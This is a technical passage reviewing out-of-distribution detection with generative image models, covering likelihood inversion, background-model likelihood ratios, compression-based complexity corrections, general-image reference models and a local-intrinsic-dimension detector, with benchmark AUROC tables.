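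Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's inductive bias, its preference for certain solutions because of its architecture and training procedure. They prove that for any bounded density, there is another that has the same value on every training image and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of OOD images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the architecture, rather than the training objective, determines which one the model learns. This explanation is compatible with misestimation but is more specific about the source of the error.

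Experiments in which a model also trains on OOD images support both views. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to raise the likelihood of Fashion-MNIST and lower that of MNIST. AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out Fashion-MNIST images fell only from −1550 to −1562, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. The architecture can therefore represent a model that ranks these two datasets correctly with little loss of likelihood, but ordinary training does not produce one. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained the same kind of separation with RealNVP, but it did not extend to other data. A flow that had learned to assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to celebrity faces still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

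It is still unclear why simple images receive high likelihoods. *Resultant* (2024), a paper on OOD detection without labels, describes the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists estimation error and the dominance of low-level features among competing explanations. A detection method that works does not show which explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that a typicality test would detect SVHN images even if their high likelihoods were purely a model error, because the test flags any score far from the training average. Subtracting a second model's score is similarly ambiguous, because it cancels the entropy of the incoming data on average but can also cancel errors that the two models share.

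## Correcting for background pixels with a second model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jie Ren and colleagues at Google and DeepMind proposed subtracting a second model's score from the first's, and tested the method on images and bacterial DNA. They attribute likelihood inversion to the parts of an input that reveal little about what it depicts, such as the black area around a handwritten digit. Those parts count towards the likelihood as much as the digit itself. The second model is meant to measure their contribution so that the subtraction removes it.

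### Background and semantic components

Ren and colleagues assume that each value $x_d$ of an input has one of two sources, and that an unobserved label $z_d$ records which. The values with the label $B$ form the background component $x_B$, which follows statistics common to the whole domain. Those with the label $S$ form the semantic component $x_S$, which carries the patterns specific to the training data. In an image of a digit, the black surround is background and the pen stroke is semantic. They also assume, for simplicity, that the two components are independent:

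$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S).$$

A detector should ideally use only $p(x_S)$, but the labels are unknown and it is often hard to say where the background ends. Ren and colleagues therefore train a reference model, a second model whose score they subtract from the first to cancel what is common to the domain. They call it the background model. If $p_\theta$ is the model of the training data and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model, the likelihood ratio, on a logarithmic scale, is

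$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}.$$

The background term vanishes if both models capture the background equally well. The semantic term is informative if $p_\theta$ is more sharply concentrated on the semantic patterns of the training data than $p_{\theta_0}$. When both conditions hold, the ratio depends almost entirely on the semantic component, and a low ratio marks an input as OOD. There is no need to locate the semantic pixels, because subtracting the two models' log-likelihoods over the whole image cancels the background terms.

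### Training on corrupted images

The background model needs training data with the usual background but without the usual objects. Ren and colleagues make such data by damaging the original images, in a procedure inspired by genetic mutation:

1. Train an autoregressive model on the original training images.
2. Copy the training images, select each value in them independently with probability $\mu$, and replace every selected value with a random one of the 256 possible intensities.
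3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the damaged copies, optionally with $L_2$ regularization, a penalty on large weights whose strength is $\lambda$.
4. Score each new image with both models and subtract.

The recommended corruption rate $\mu$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, which replaces about 80 to 160 of the 784 pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image. The randomly replaced pixels break up outlines and textures, but most of a black background stays black, so the second model can still learn that black pixels usually follow black pixels. The weight penalty also keeps the second model from memorising details. Scoring takes twice as long as with a single model.

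### An example with 784 pixels

An invented example shows how the subtraction can restore the right order. Suppose a model trained on clothing and its background model both give every background pixel a log-likelihood of −0.1 nats. A garment has 400 background pixels and 384 object pixels, while a digit has 630 and 154. The clothing model predicts the digit's object pixels less well.

| Log-likelihood in nats | Garment | Digit |
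|---|---|---|
| Background pixels, either model | 400 × −0.1 = −40 | 630 × −0.1 = −63 |
| Object pixels, clothing model | 384 × −3 = −1,152 | 154 × −4 = −616 |
| Total, clothing model | −1,192 | −679 |
| Object pixels, background model | 384 × −3.5 = −1,344 | 154 × −3.9 = −601 |
| Total, background model | −1,384 | −664 |
| Likelihood ratio | 192 | −15 |

The digit's likelihood is 513 nats higher because it has fewer pixels that are hard to predict, even though the clothing model predicts each of its object pixels worse. The background model is worse than the clothing model at predicting garments, because the corruption hid some of their patterns. It is slightly better at predicting pen strokes, because its predictions are less confident. The ratio is therefore 207 nats higher for the garment. Ren and colleagues measured a similar gap in likelihoods, with their clothing model averaging about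 −1,587 nats on Fashion-MNIST and −891 on MNIST.

Real background pixels cannot cancel as exactly as those in the table. A corner pixel that is black in every original image stays black after corruption with probability $1 - \mu + \mu/256$, so a background model that fits the corrupted data perfectly gives it −0.105 nats at $\mu = 0.1$ and −0.355 nats at $\mu = 0.3$. The clothing model can give it nearly 0. The difference raises the ratio in proportion to the number of background pixels, which favours digits. If the background model in the example gave each background pixel −0.355 nats instead of −0.1, the ratios would be 294 for the garment and 145 for the digit. The order would still be right, but the gap would shrink from 207 to 149 nats. Stronger corruption therefore hides more of the objects but makes the model of the background less accurate.

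### Results on clothing and photographs

Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++ for both models. Under the model trained on Fashion-MNIST, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of zero-valued (black) pixels. The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals among the clothing and mostly ones among the digits, both of which leave much of the picture black.

PixelCNN++ scores every pixel separately, so Ren and colleagues could plot the scores as heatmaps. Background pixels contribute the most to the raw likelihood for both clothes and digits, while object pixels stand out in the ratio. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019) point out that the background is mostly a string of zeros, which a model learns very easily, and that MNIST images have much more of it than the clothing images. A walkthrough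 by Seldon, which publishes an open-source version of the detector, shows pixel by pixel that both models give the background high probabilities, so subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes its contribution.

These observations fit the background explanation, but the correlation would also be high if the model favoured smooth regions of any colour, as the experiments of Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest. A black surround is the smoothest region an image can have.

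The improvement in detection was large on both classic pairs. The table gives the mean AUROC over ten training runs.

| Pair | Raw likelihood | Ratio, corruption only | Ratio, corruption and weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |

Most clothing images had positive ratios, while the ratios of digits clustered around zero. Shirts and bags of a typical shape had the highest ratios. Striped dresses and sandals with high straps had the lowest, so the detector would raise false alarms mainly for rare designs.

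Results on CIFAR-10 varied widely between runs. The paper gives a standard error of 0.042 for the last figure in the table. With ten runs, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.13, so at least one run must have been far worse than 0.930. Ensembles of classifiers, which need category labels, did slightly better on this pair, at up to 0.946. The meta-reviewer at NeurIPS 2019, where the paper appeared, asked for these results to balance the presentation.

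As a comparison, Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell original images from corrupted ones and used its log-odds as a score. If such a classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and separates them as well as possible, its log-odds equal the logarithm of the ratio of the two true densities. In theory it therefore measures the same quantity as the two generative models, but its AUROC on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST was only 0.455. The comparison is not exact, because the team tuned the classifier's corruption rate separately and never raised it above 0.1. Still, digits appear in neither the original nor the corrupted training data, so any score for them is an extrapolation. The gap between 0.455 and the likelihood ratio's 0.973 suggests that much of the ratio's success comes from the inductive bias that shapes how PixelCNN++ extrapolates.

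### Dependence between object and background

Objects and backgrounds are not independent in real images. A NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of darkening a picture, which changes both together. Even in Fashion-MNIST, where the background is plain black, the outline of a shirt determines which pixels belong to the background.

For autoregressive models, the method can do with a weaker assumption. Their log-likelihood is already a sum over positions, so one can sort the terms into two groups without assuming anything about independence:

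$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{d:\,z_d = B} \log p_\theta(x_d \mid x_{<d}) + \sum_{d:\,z_d = S} \log p_\theta(x_d \mid x_{<d}),$$

where $x_{<d}$ stands for all values before $x_d$. The background cancels if both models give the same total for the terms in the first sum. This is plausible in the middle of a black area. It is less plausible at the edge of a sleeve, where the position of the next black pixel depends on the shape of the garment, and a model of clothing should predict it better than a model of damaged clothing. Such a pixel is background by its colour but carries semantic information, so neither label fits it well. In Fashion-MNIST these pixels are a small minority.

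### Photographs without a black surround

CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have no uniform, zero-valued background, so a count of black pixels cannot explain the improvement from 0.095 to 0.930. Ren and colleagues report that background pixels also account for the high likelihoods of some CIFAR-10 photographs, but "background" there must mean something like sky, a wall or another easily predicted area.

The entropy identity from the previous section gives a reason for the improvement that does not need the split into two components. Applying it to both models for OOD data with distribution $Q$, and subtracting the background model's average from the main model's, gives

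$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathrm{LLR}] = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_{\theta_0}) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

The entropy cancels in the average ratio, whether it was low because of a black surround or because of smooth colours. The average ratio for house numbers is therefore low if the background model fits them about as well as the main model does. For this, the background model must learn the smoothness of photographs from copies with random specks, and how well it can do so depends on the corruption rate. The same formula applies to the training distribution, where the main model should fit clearly better than the background model.

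The harder problem with photographs is that familiar and unfamiliar objects often appear against similar backgrounds. *Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 as its main example and reports an AUROC of 0.520 on this pair for the likelihood of a diffusion model. Its method also subtracts the background's contribution, but needs no second model. It adds moderate noise to an image, then removes it with a model trained on familiar images. This tends to turn an unfamiliar object into a familiar one while leaving the background mostly unchanged. In one illustration, a model trained on churches turns a bridge into a church. The score is the perceptual difference between the image and its altered version, minus the difference from repeating the procedure on the altered version. That second difference should come mostly from the background, because the object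 is already familiar. The method reached an AUROC of 0.775 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, but only 0.577 when the two datasets were swapped.

### Choosing the corruption rate

The corruption rate and the weight penalty cannot be set from in-distribution data alone, because the right values are those that best separate this data from OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues chose them using additional OOD datasets, separate from those in the final test. They used NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces, for the Fashion-MNIST model and greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model. The best corruption rate was 0.1 for CIFAR-10, but for Fashion-MNIST it was 0.3 in most runs, which is outside the recommended range. A method that needs such datasets loses part of the main advantage of generative detectors. The background model itself trains only on corrupted in-distribution images,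 so *The Signal in the Noise* is not quite right to describe it as trained on OOD data, although its settings did depend on such data.

Ren and colleagues used simulated OOD inputs to choose the settings. They replaced 2% of the pixels in Fashion-MNIST images at random and found that a corruption rate of 0.1 and a weight penalty of 100 best detected the altered images. The resulting detector reached 0.958 on MNIST, while the settings chosen with NotMNIST gave 0.996 in a comparable run. They conclude that the settings are easy to tune.

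Their own measurements give reason for doubt. The table shows AUROC for each combination of settings, with NotMNIST and with the simulated inputs.

| Weight penalty $\lambda$ | NotMNIST, $\mu$ = 0.1 | $\mu$ = 0.2 | $\mu$ = 0.3 | Simulated, $\mu$ = 0.1 | $\mu$ = 0.2 | $\mu$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| 10 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.489 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
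| 100 | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.857 |

Tuning on the letters would select the strongest corruption, whereas tuning on the simulated inputs would select the weakest. The settings chosen by simulation detect digits at 0.958 but letters at only 0.414, which is worse than guessing. Six of the nine combinations fall below 0.5 on letters, and the best reaches 0.798. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the real and simulated inputs led to different conclusions about suitable settings. The larger concern is that nearly perfect detection of digits did not extend to letters, which are also single greyscale characters.

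Scaling input values to between −1 and 1 before training reduced AUROC on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST to 0.936, perhaps because the background model started from a worse initial state. On CIFAR-10, the same scaling made the results more stable.

Later work raises similar reservations. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects to the two additional settings, the extra training, and the condition that both models capture the background equally well. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, notes that users must first work out the background statistics of their own data. Random specks suit images of clothing because they destroy the outline of a garment more thoroughly than they destroy the plain background. Whether a corruption has the same effect on other data has to be checked separately for each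 kind.

### Tests with other models and datasets

Ren and colleagues tested only two pairs of image datasets, and only with PixelCNN++. *Shaken, and Stirred* (Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) tested the likelihood ratio on many more pairs, training a simpler version of PixelCNN++ on five greyscale and six colour datasets and scoring each against several others. The likelihood ratio did worse than Ren and colleagues had reported, and the paper concludes that the method's success depends on the architecture. The paper's own method, which subtracts the same model's score for rotated and mirrored copies of the image, did better than the likelihood ratio by about 48% on greyscale images and 80% on colour ones. If these percentages compare average AUROCs, the likelihood ratio averaged no more than about 0.56 on colour images, since no AUROC can exceed 1.

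The method also transfers poorly to variational autoencoders (VAEs). In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) trained a VAE and a background VAE on each dataset, tried corruption rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and kept the best. *Resultant* reports a second set of VAE experiments with a different decoder.

| Pair | Raw, Xiao and colleagues | Ratio, Xiao and colleagues | Raw, *Resultant* | Ratio, *Resultant* |
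|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.201 | 0.924 | 0.235 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.298 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.572 | 0.703 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.936 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

Both sets of experiments confirm the result on clothing and digits, where the images have a literal black background. In both, the ratio fails on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, where it hardly improves on the raw likelihood. *Resultant* found the same with CIFAR-100 as the training data, with a score of 0.246. The two sets of experiments give different results on celebrity faces, possibly because they used different decoders.

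Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the short hidden code of a VAE. PixelCNN models each pixel separately, so small differences in how well the two models predict each pixel can add up over the image. A VAE must pass the whole image through the code, which loses detail and smooths out the background, leaving less contrast between the two models. Their measurements fit this account. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the average scores differed by 1.18 bits per dimension under PixelCNN but by only 0.49 under the VAE. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, where the ratio worked, the VAE's gap of 1.02 was close to PixelCNN's 1.17.

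The last row of the table shows a cost that tests on the two classic pairs cannot reveal. A model trained on SVHN already detects CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly by raw likelihood, and the subtraction makes it slightly worse. *Resultant* asks of every new score whether it at least matches the raw likelihood, and measures this by the change in the gap between the average in-distribution and OOD scores. For the likelihood ratio, with $P$ as the in-distribution data, the change is

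$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_{\theta_0}] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p_{\theta_0}].$$

The subtraction widens the gap only if the background model shows the inversion too, giving OOD inputs the higher average likelihood. If the OOD inputs are more complex than the training data, the background model will usually give them a lower likelihood, and subtracting its score removes useful evidence. For example, when Xiao and colleagues used a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST to detect house numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.999 with the raw likelihood to 0.785 with the ratio.

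## Correcting for image complexity with compressors and general image models

The settings of a background model trained on corrupted images are hard to choose without OOD data. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Joan Serrà and colleagues avoided training a second model by using an ordinary image compressor, such as PNG, as the reference model. A compressor relies on the smoothness common to most images, and its output length is already measured in bits, as a log-likelihood can be. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the compressor with a generative model trained on a broad collection of images. Kamkari and colleagues instead estimated an image's simplicity from the trained model.

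### Compressed size and likelihood

Serrà and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and used it to score twelve datasets, all resized to 32 × 32 colour images. Images of a single colour had the highest average likelihood, followed by Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Random noise had the lowest, below traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

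In a more controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues divided images of random noise into square blocks and replaced each block with its average colour. The blocks ranged from 2 × 2 pixels to the full 32 × 32, which leaves a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily with block size, and they concluded that complexity plays a major role in the likelihood.

However, averaging also reduces contrast. The average of 1,024 random intensities has a standard deviation of only about 2.3 levels, compared with 74 for a single intensity, so the images with the largest blocks are all close to mid-grey. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that moving pixels towards mid-grey raises the likelihood. Two of the twelve datasets, one of random noise and one of images each filled with a single random colour, better separate the effects of complexity and contrast. Individual pixel values have the same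 uniform distribution in both. Yet the noise had the lowest likelihoods and the single colours the highest, so the difference must come from how well pixels can be predicted from each other.

A natural measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the image. No algorithm can compute it, but the output of a lossless compressor gives an upper bound. If $|C(x)|$ is the length of the compressed image in bits, without the file header, and $D$ the number of input values, the complexity estimate is

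$$L(x) = \frac{|C(x)|}{D}.$$

Serrà and colleagues tried PNG, JPEG 2000 and FLIF, a newer format that usually gives the smallest files. Across all datasets, $L(x)$ correlated with log-likelihood at between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and at about −0.77 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. As a detector, compressed size alone performed almost the same as Glow's likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.077 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, compared with 0.083 for Glow.

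### Subtracting the compressed size

The proposed score is the model's bits per dimension minus the compressor's:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x).$$

A high score marks an input as OOD. A lossless code that spends $|C(x)|$ bits on an image corresponds to a probability of $p_0(x) = 2^{-|C(x)|}$, so the score is also

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{D}\log_2 \frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Apart from its sign and scale, this score is the likelihood ratio from the previous section with a compressor as the reference model. Serrà and colleagues describe the compressor as a universal model that can handle any image but does not specialise in one kind. The trained model should assign higher likelihoods than the compressor to images like the training data and lose this advantage on other images, whether simple or complex.

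In the 2018 measurements, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 saves 1.075 bits per dimension on the average house number, which therefore gets a higher score than the average CIFAR-10 image only if the compressor saves more than that. With SVHN as the training data, the compressor must instead save less than the SVHN model does. PNG's design does not ensure that its saving falls between these two values.

The table gives the AUROC of models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

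| OOD images | Glow, raw | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, raw | PixelCNN++, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction helps most with simple images and least with photographs that are about as complex as the training data. On Tiny ImageNet, it made PixelCNN++ worse when the compressor was FLIF, but not when it was PNG (0.657) or JPEG 2000 (0.735).

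Serrà and colleagues call the score parameter-free, but the choice of compressor is in effect a parameter. For Glow, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN was 0.787 with PNG, 0.974 with JPEG 2000 and 0.950 with FLIF. On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, the figures were 0.841, 0.493 and 0.997. JPEG 2000 was thus the best of the three compressors on the first pair but no better than chance on the second. Results also depended on model size, with the smallest of three Glow models reaching only 0.765 on SVHN, compared with 0.950 for the largest.

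### Retests on held-out images

The last row of the table points to a flaw in the evaluation. Held-out CIFAR-10 images come from the training distribution, so a detector should score 0.5 on them, but Glow's corrected score was 0.618. It was higher because the in-distribution scores came from the training images themselves, as Serrà and colleagues confirmed to Schirrmeister and colleagues in correspondence. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 therefore reflects the difference between images the model trained on and images it did not.

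Serrà and colleagues could not supply their code or models, so Schirrmeister and colleagues reimplemented the method with PNG and tested it on held-out images. They obtained 0.754 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, which is much lower than 0.950 but close to the 0.787 that Serrà and colleagues had reported for PNG. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the compressor rather than the use of training images.

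The reimplementation revealed a more serious problem when SVHN was the training data, a case the original paper did not test. Three later studies retested the correction with other models.

| Test | Model | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, raw | Corrected | SVHN vs CIFAR-10, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | Glow | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.983 | 0.744 |
| Kamkari and colleagues | spline flow | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.987 | 0.771 |
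| Kim and Yoon | ResFlow | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Javid and colleagues | diffusion | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.625 |

With Glow and the spline flow, the correction improved detection in one direction and worsened it in the other. ResFlow's AUROC barely fell on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, but it dropped from 0.979 to 0.341 on MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST. For the diffusion model, the correction made no useful difference on either pair, and the average AUROC over twelve pairs was 0.576 with the correction and 0.584 with the likelihood alone.

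Kamkari and colleagues also varied the weight of the complexity term. The weights that improved detection where the likelihood was inverted did poorly where the likelihood already worked. Another option is to treat likelihood and complexity as separate measurements. Kim and colleagues describe several methods that collect such statistics in a vector and estimate how common each combination is in the training data. Kim and Yoon tested one that fits a mixture of Gaussians. It scored 0.892 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.992 on MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST, but only 0.405 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, where the raw likelihood scored 0.635.

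### A reference model trained on general images

Schirrmeister and colleagues kept the idea of a general reference but replaced the compressor with a second generative model. They regard CIFAR-10 and SVHN as narrow parts of a broad distribution of natural images. To approximate the broad distribution, they trained Glow on a million random images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They then continued training a copy of this model on the in-distribution data alone, and used the difference between the two log-likelihoods as the score:

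$$\log p_{\mathrm{in}}(x) - \log p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x).$$

A low difference marks an input as OOD. Unlike a background model trained on corrupted images, the same general model can be used with many training sets. Its varied training data also make it more likely to fit OOD images well, which lowers their average ratio.

The next table shows AUROC with each reference model. "Tiny" refers to models trained on 80 Million Tiny Images.

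| In-distribution model and pair | Raw | PNG | Tiny Glow | Tiny PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| Glow, SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.126 | 0.823 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.635 |
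| PixelCNN++, SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With matching architectures, the ratio improves on the raw likelihood in both directions, unlike the compressor. On SVHN, the general Glow model scores 2.34 bits per dimension and the specialised one 2.06, a difference of about 860 bits per image. On CIFAR-10, the difference is only about 150 bits. The ratio therefore provides a weaker signal when the training data are as varied as CIFAR-10.

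### Why the architectures should match

The AUROC of 0.166 comes from subtracting a PixelCNN++ reference from a Glow model. One can split this ratio into two parts, with $G$ for Glow and $P$ for PixelCNN++:

$$\log p^{G}_{\mathrm{in}} - \log p^{P}_{\mathrm{gen}} = \big(\log p^{G}_{\mathrm{in}} - \log p^{G}_{\mathrm{gen}}\big) - \big(\log p^{P}_{\mathrm{gen}} - \log p^{G}_{\mathrm{gen}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the useful ratio, which compares a specialised Glow with a general one. The second is the advantage of PixelCNN++ over Glow when both are trained on the same general images. This advantage depends on the inductive biases of the two architectures and carries no information about the in-distribution data. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that it is very large on CIFAR images and smaller on SVHN. Subtracting it therefore lowers the scores of the in-distribution CIFAR images more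 than those of SVHN, which restores the inversion. Specialised training gained only about 0.05 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so even a modest difference between architectures can outweigh that gain.

The opposite mismatch, a PixelCNN++ model with a Glow reference, scored 0.948 on the same pair. Here the advantage of PixelCNN++ is added instead of subtracted, which happens to favour CIFAR-10, but a user could not count on this with other data. Averaged over nine pairs, the matching reference scored higher for both Glow (0.857 compared with 0.532) and PixelCNN++ (0.870 compared with 0.862), although the margin for PixelCNN++ was small.

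Shared starting weights also seem to help. Schirrmeister and colleagues compared two Glow models trained on CIFAR-100, one starting from the general model and the other from a model already trained on CIFAR-100. When they subtracted the general model's score, the model that started from the general one was about 6% better at detection. They take this as further evidence that more similar models cancel each other's biases better. They explain that PNG hurts detection on SVHN because a compressor shares neither Glow's architecture nor its weights, and so encodes the smoothness of images differently.

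The general reference does not reliably separate similar datasets. With Glow, AUROC was 0.668 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and only 0.528 when the two were swapped.

### Brain scans

To test the method outside ordinary photographs, Schirrmeister and colleagues used BRATS, a dataset of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. It contains four types of scan, which show the same anatomy with different contrasts. The researchers treated one type as in-distribution and the other three as OOD.

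| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.533 |
| Ratio to a model of Tiny Images | 0.683 |
| Ratio to a model of MRI scans | 0.783 |

A reference trained on everyday photographs helped even with medical scans, presumably because both have smooth local structure. A reference from the same domain helped more, but the MRI reference had been trained on all four types of scan, including the three that counted as OOD. A hospital could collect varied scans, but it could not be sure they included the OOD types it would later encounter. The test therefore gives a favourable estimate of how much a domain-specific reference can help.

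Schirrmeister and colleagues expect the approach to work for text and audio too, though they tested it on neither. For text, the reference data would be a general collection such as Wikitext-2. In audio, as in images, neighbouring signal values depend strongly on each other.

### Training against general images

The general images can also serve as negative examples. Schirrmeister and colleagues added an outlier loss to the training of the in-distribution model. For a general image $x_g$, it is

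$$L_o = -\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\mathrm{gen}}(x_g) - \log p_{\mathrm{in}}(x_g)}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is large if the in-distribution model gives the image a higher likelihood than the general model does, so training pushes that likelihood down. The constant $T$, set to 1,000, scales down the differences between log-likelihoods, which can run to thousands. The weight $\lambda$ was 6,000. The team chose both values in a short manual search on CIFAR-10, and they also worked for PixelCNN++.

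| Glow trained on CIFAR-10, tested against | Raw | Raw, with outlier loss | Ratio | Ratio, with outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.849 | 0.668 | 0.845 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.693 | 0.949 | 0.892 | 0.941 |

After this training, the raw likelihood works about as well as the ratio on two of the three datasets, so the second model is hardly needed for scoring. An older loss, which requires a fixed margin between the likelihoods of familiar and general images, made training less stable, and the raw likelihood then reached an AUROC of 0.842 on SVHN.

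The outlier loss trains the model on examples of what it should reject. The gain on CIFAR-100 calls for particular caution because CIFAR-100 is a labelled selection from Tiny Images, so the negative examples include similar pictures. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the loss raised the ratio's AUROC only from 0.528 to 0.598.

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive images and derogatory labels. Anyone using the method now needs another general image collection, and the published results do not show how much performance depends on which collection is used.

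### Simplicity as a low number of dimensions

Compressors and general image models both add outside knowledge about images. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* uses no such knowledge and measures simplicity by local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of directions in which the data can vary around a given point. A point on a circle drawn on paper has two coordinates but an LID of 1, because it can move only along the curve. Images of digits vary in fewer ways than photographs, so their LID should be lower.

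LID helps to explain how a model can give house numbers a high likelihood and yet never generate one. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a high density means little if the volume is tiny. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a model in three dimensions that mixes two distant Gaussians. The Gaussian for familiar data is a thin disc, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The one for unfamiliar data is a needle, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in two, and receives only a share $\delta$ of the probability. The ratio of the densities at their centres is

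$$\frac{p(\text{needle})}{p(\text{disc})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the density is about a thousand times higher at the needle's centre, although only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

The same reasoning explains why inversion usually occurs in only one direction. If the OOD data had more dimensions than the training data, a high density around them would cover a large volume and so contain a large share of the probability, and the model would generate such images. The argument does not explain why the density should rise around house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that flows mostly learn local relations between pixels to explain this.

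### Estimating the dimension from the model

Most estimators of intrinsic dimension use a point's nearest neighbours in a dataset. They don't work for an OOD input, which has no close neighbours in the training data, so Kamkari and colleagues estimate local intrinsic dimension (LID) from the trained model.

A flow turns a noise vector into an image. The matrix of derivatives of this map has $D$ singular values, which measure how strongly the image responds to small changes of the noise in different directions. None is zero, because the map is invertible, but many are so small that changing the noise in those directions hardly changes the image. The LID estimate is therefore the number of singular values above a threshold $\tau$.

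For a diffusion model, the estimator adds a little noise to the image many times and records the direction of the network's correction to each noisy copy. These corrections point back towards the data and are perpendicular to the directions in which the data vary. Subtracting the number of independent corrections from $D$ therefore gives the LID. The method needs more than $D$ noisy copies, or over 3,000 for a small colour image.

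The threshold $\tau$ can be set without OOD data. Kamkari and colleagues adjusted it until the average estimate for 80 training images matched that of a standard nearest-neighbour method. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the flow reached an AUROC of 0.936 with this calibration and 0.730 with a fixed threshold of $10^{-10}$.

### Two thresholds

The detector flags an input if either its likelihood or its LID is low:

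$$\log p(x) < \psi_L \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{LID}(x) < \psi_{\mathrm{LID}}.$$

A simple OOD image may pass the likelihood test but should fail the LID test. A complex one should fail the likelihood test. Both tests are necessary. With LID alone, the flow scored 0.936 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but 0.014 when the datasets were swapped.

| Pair | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
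|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
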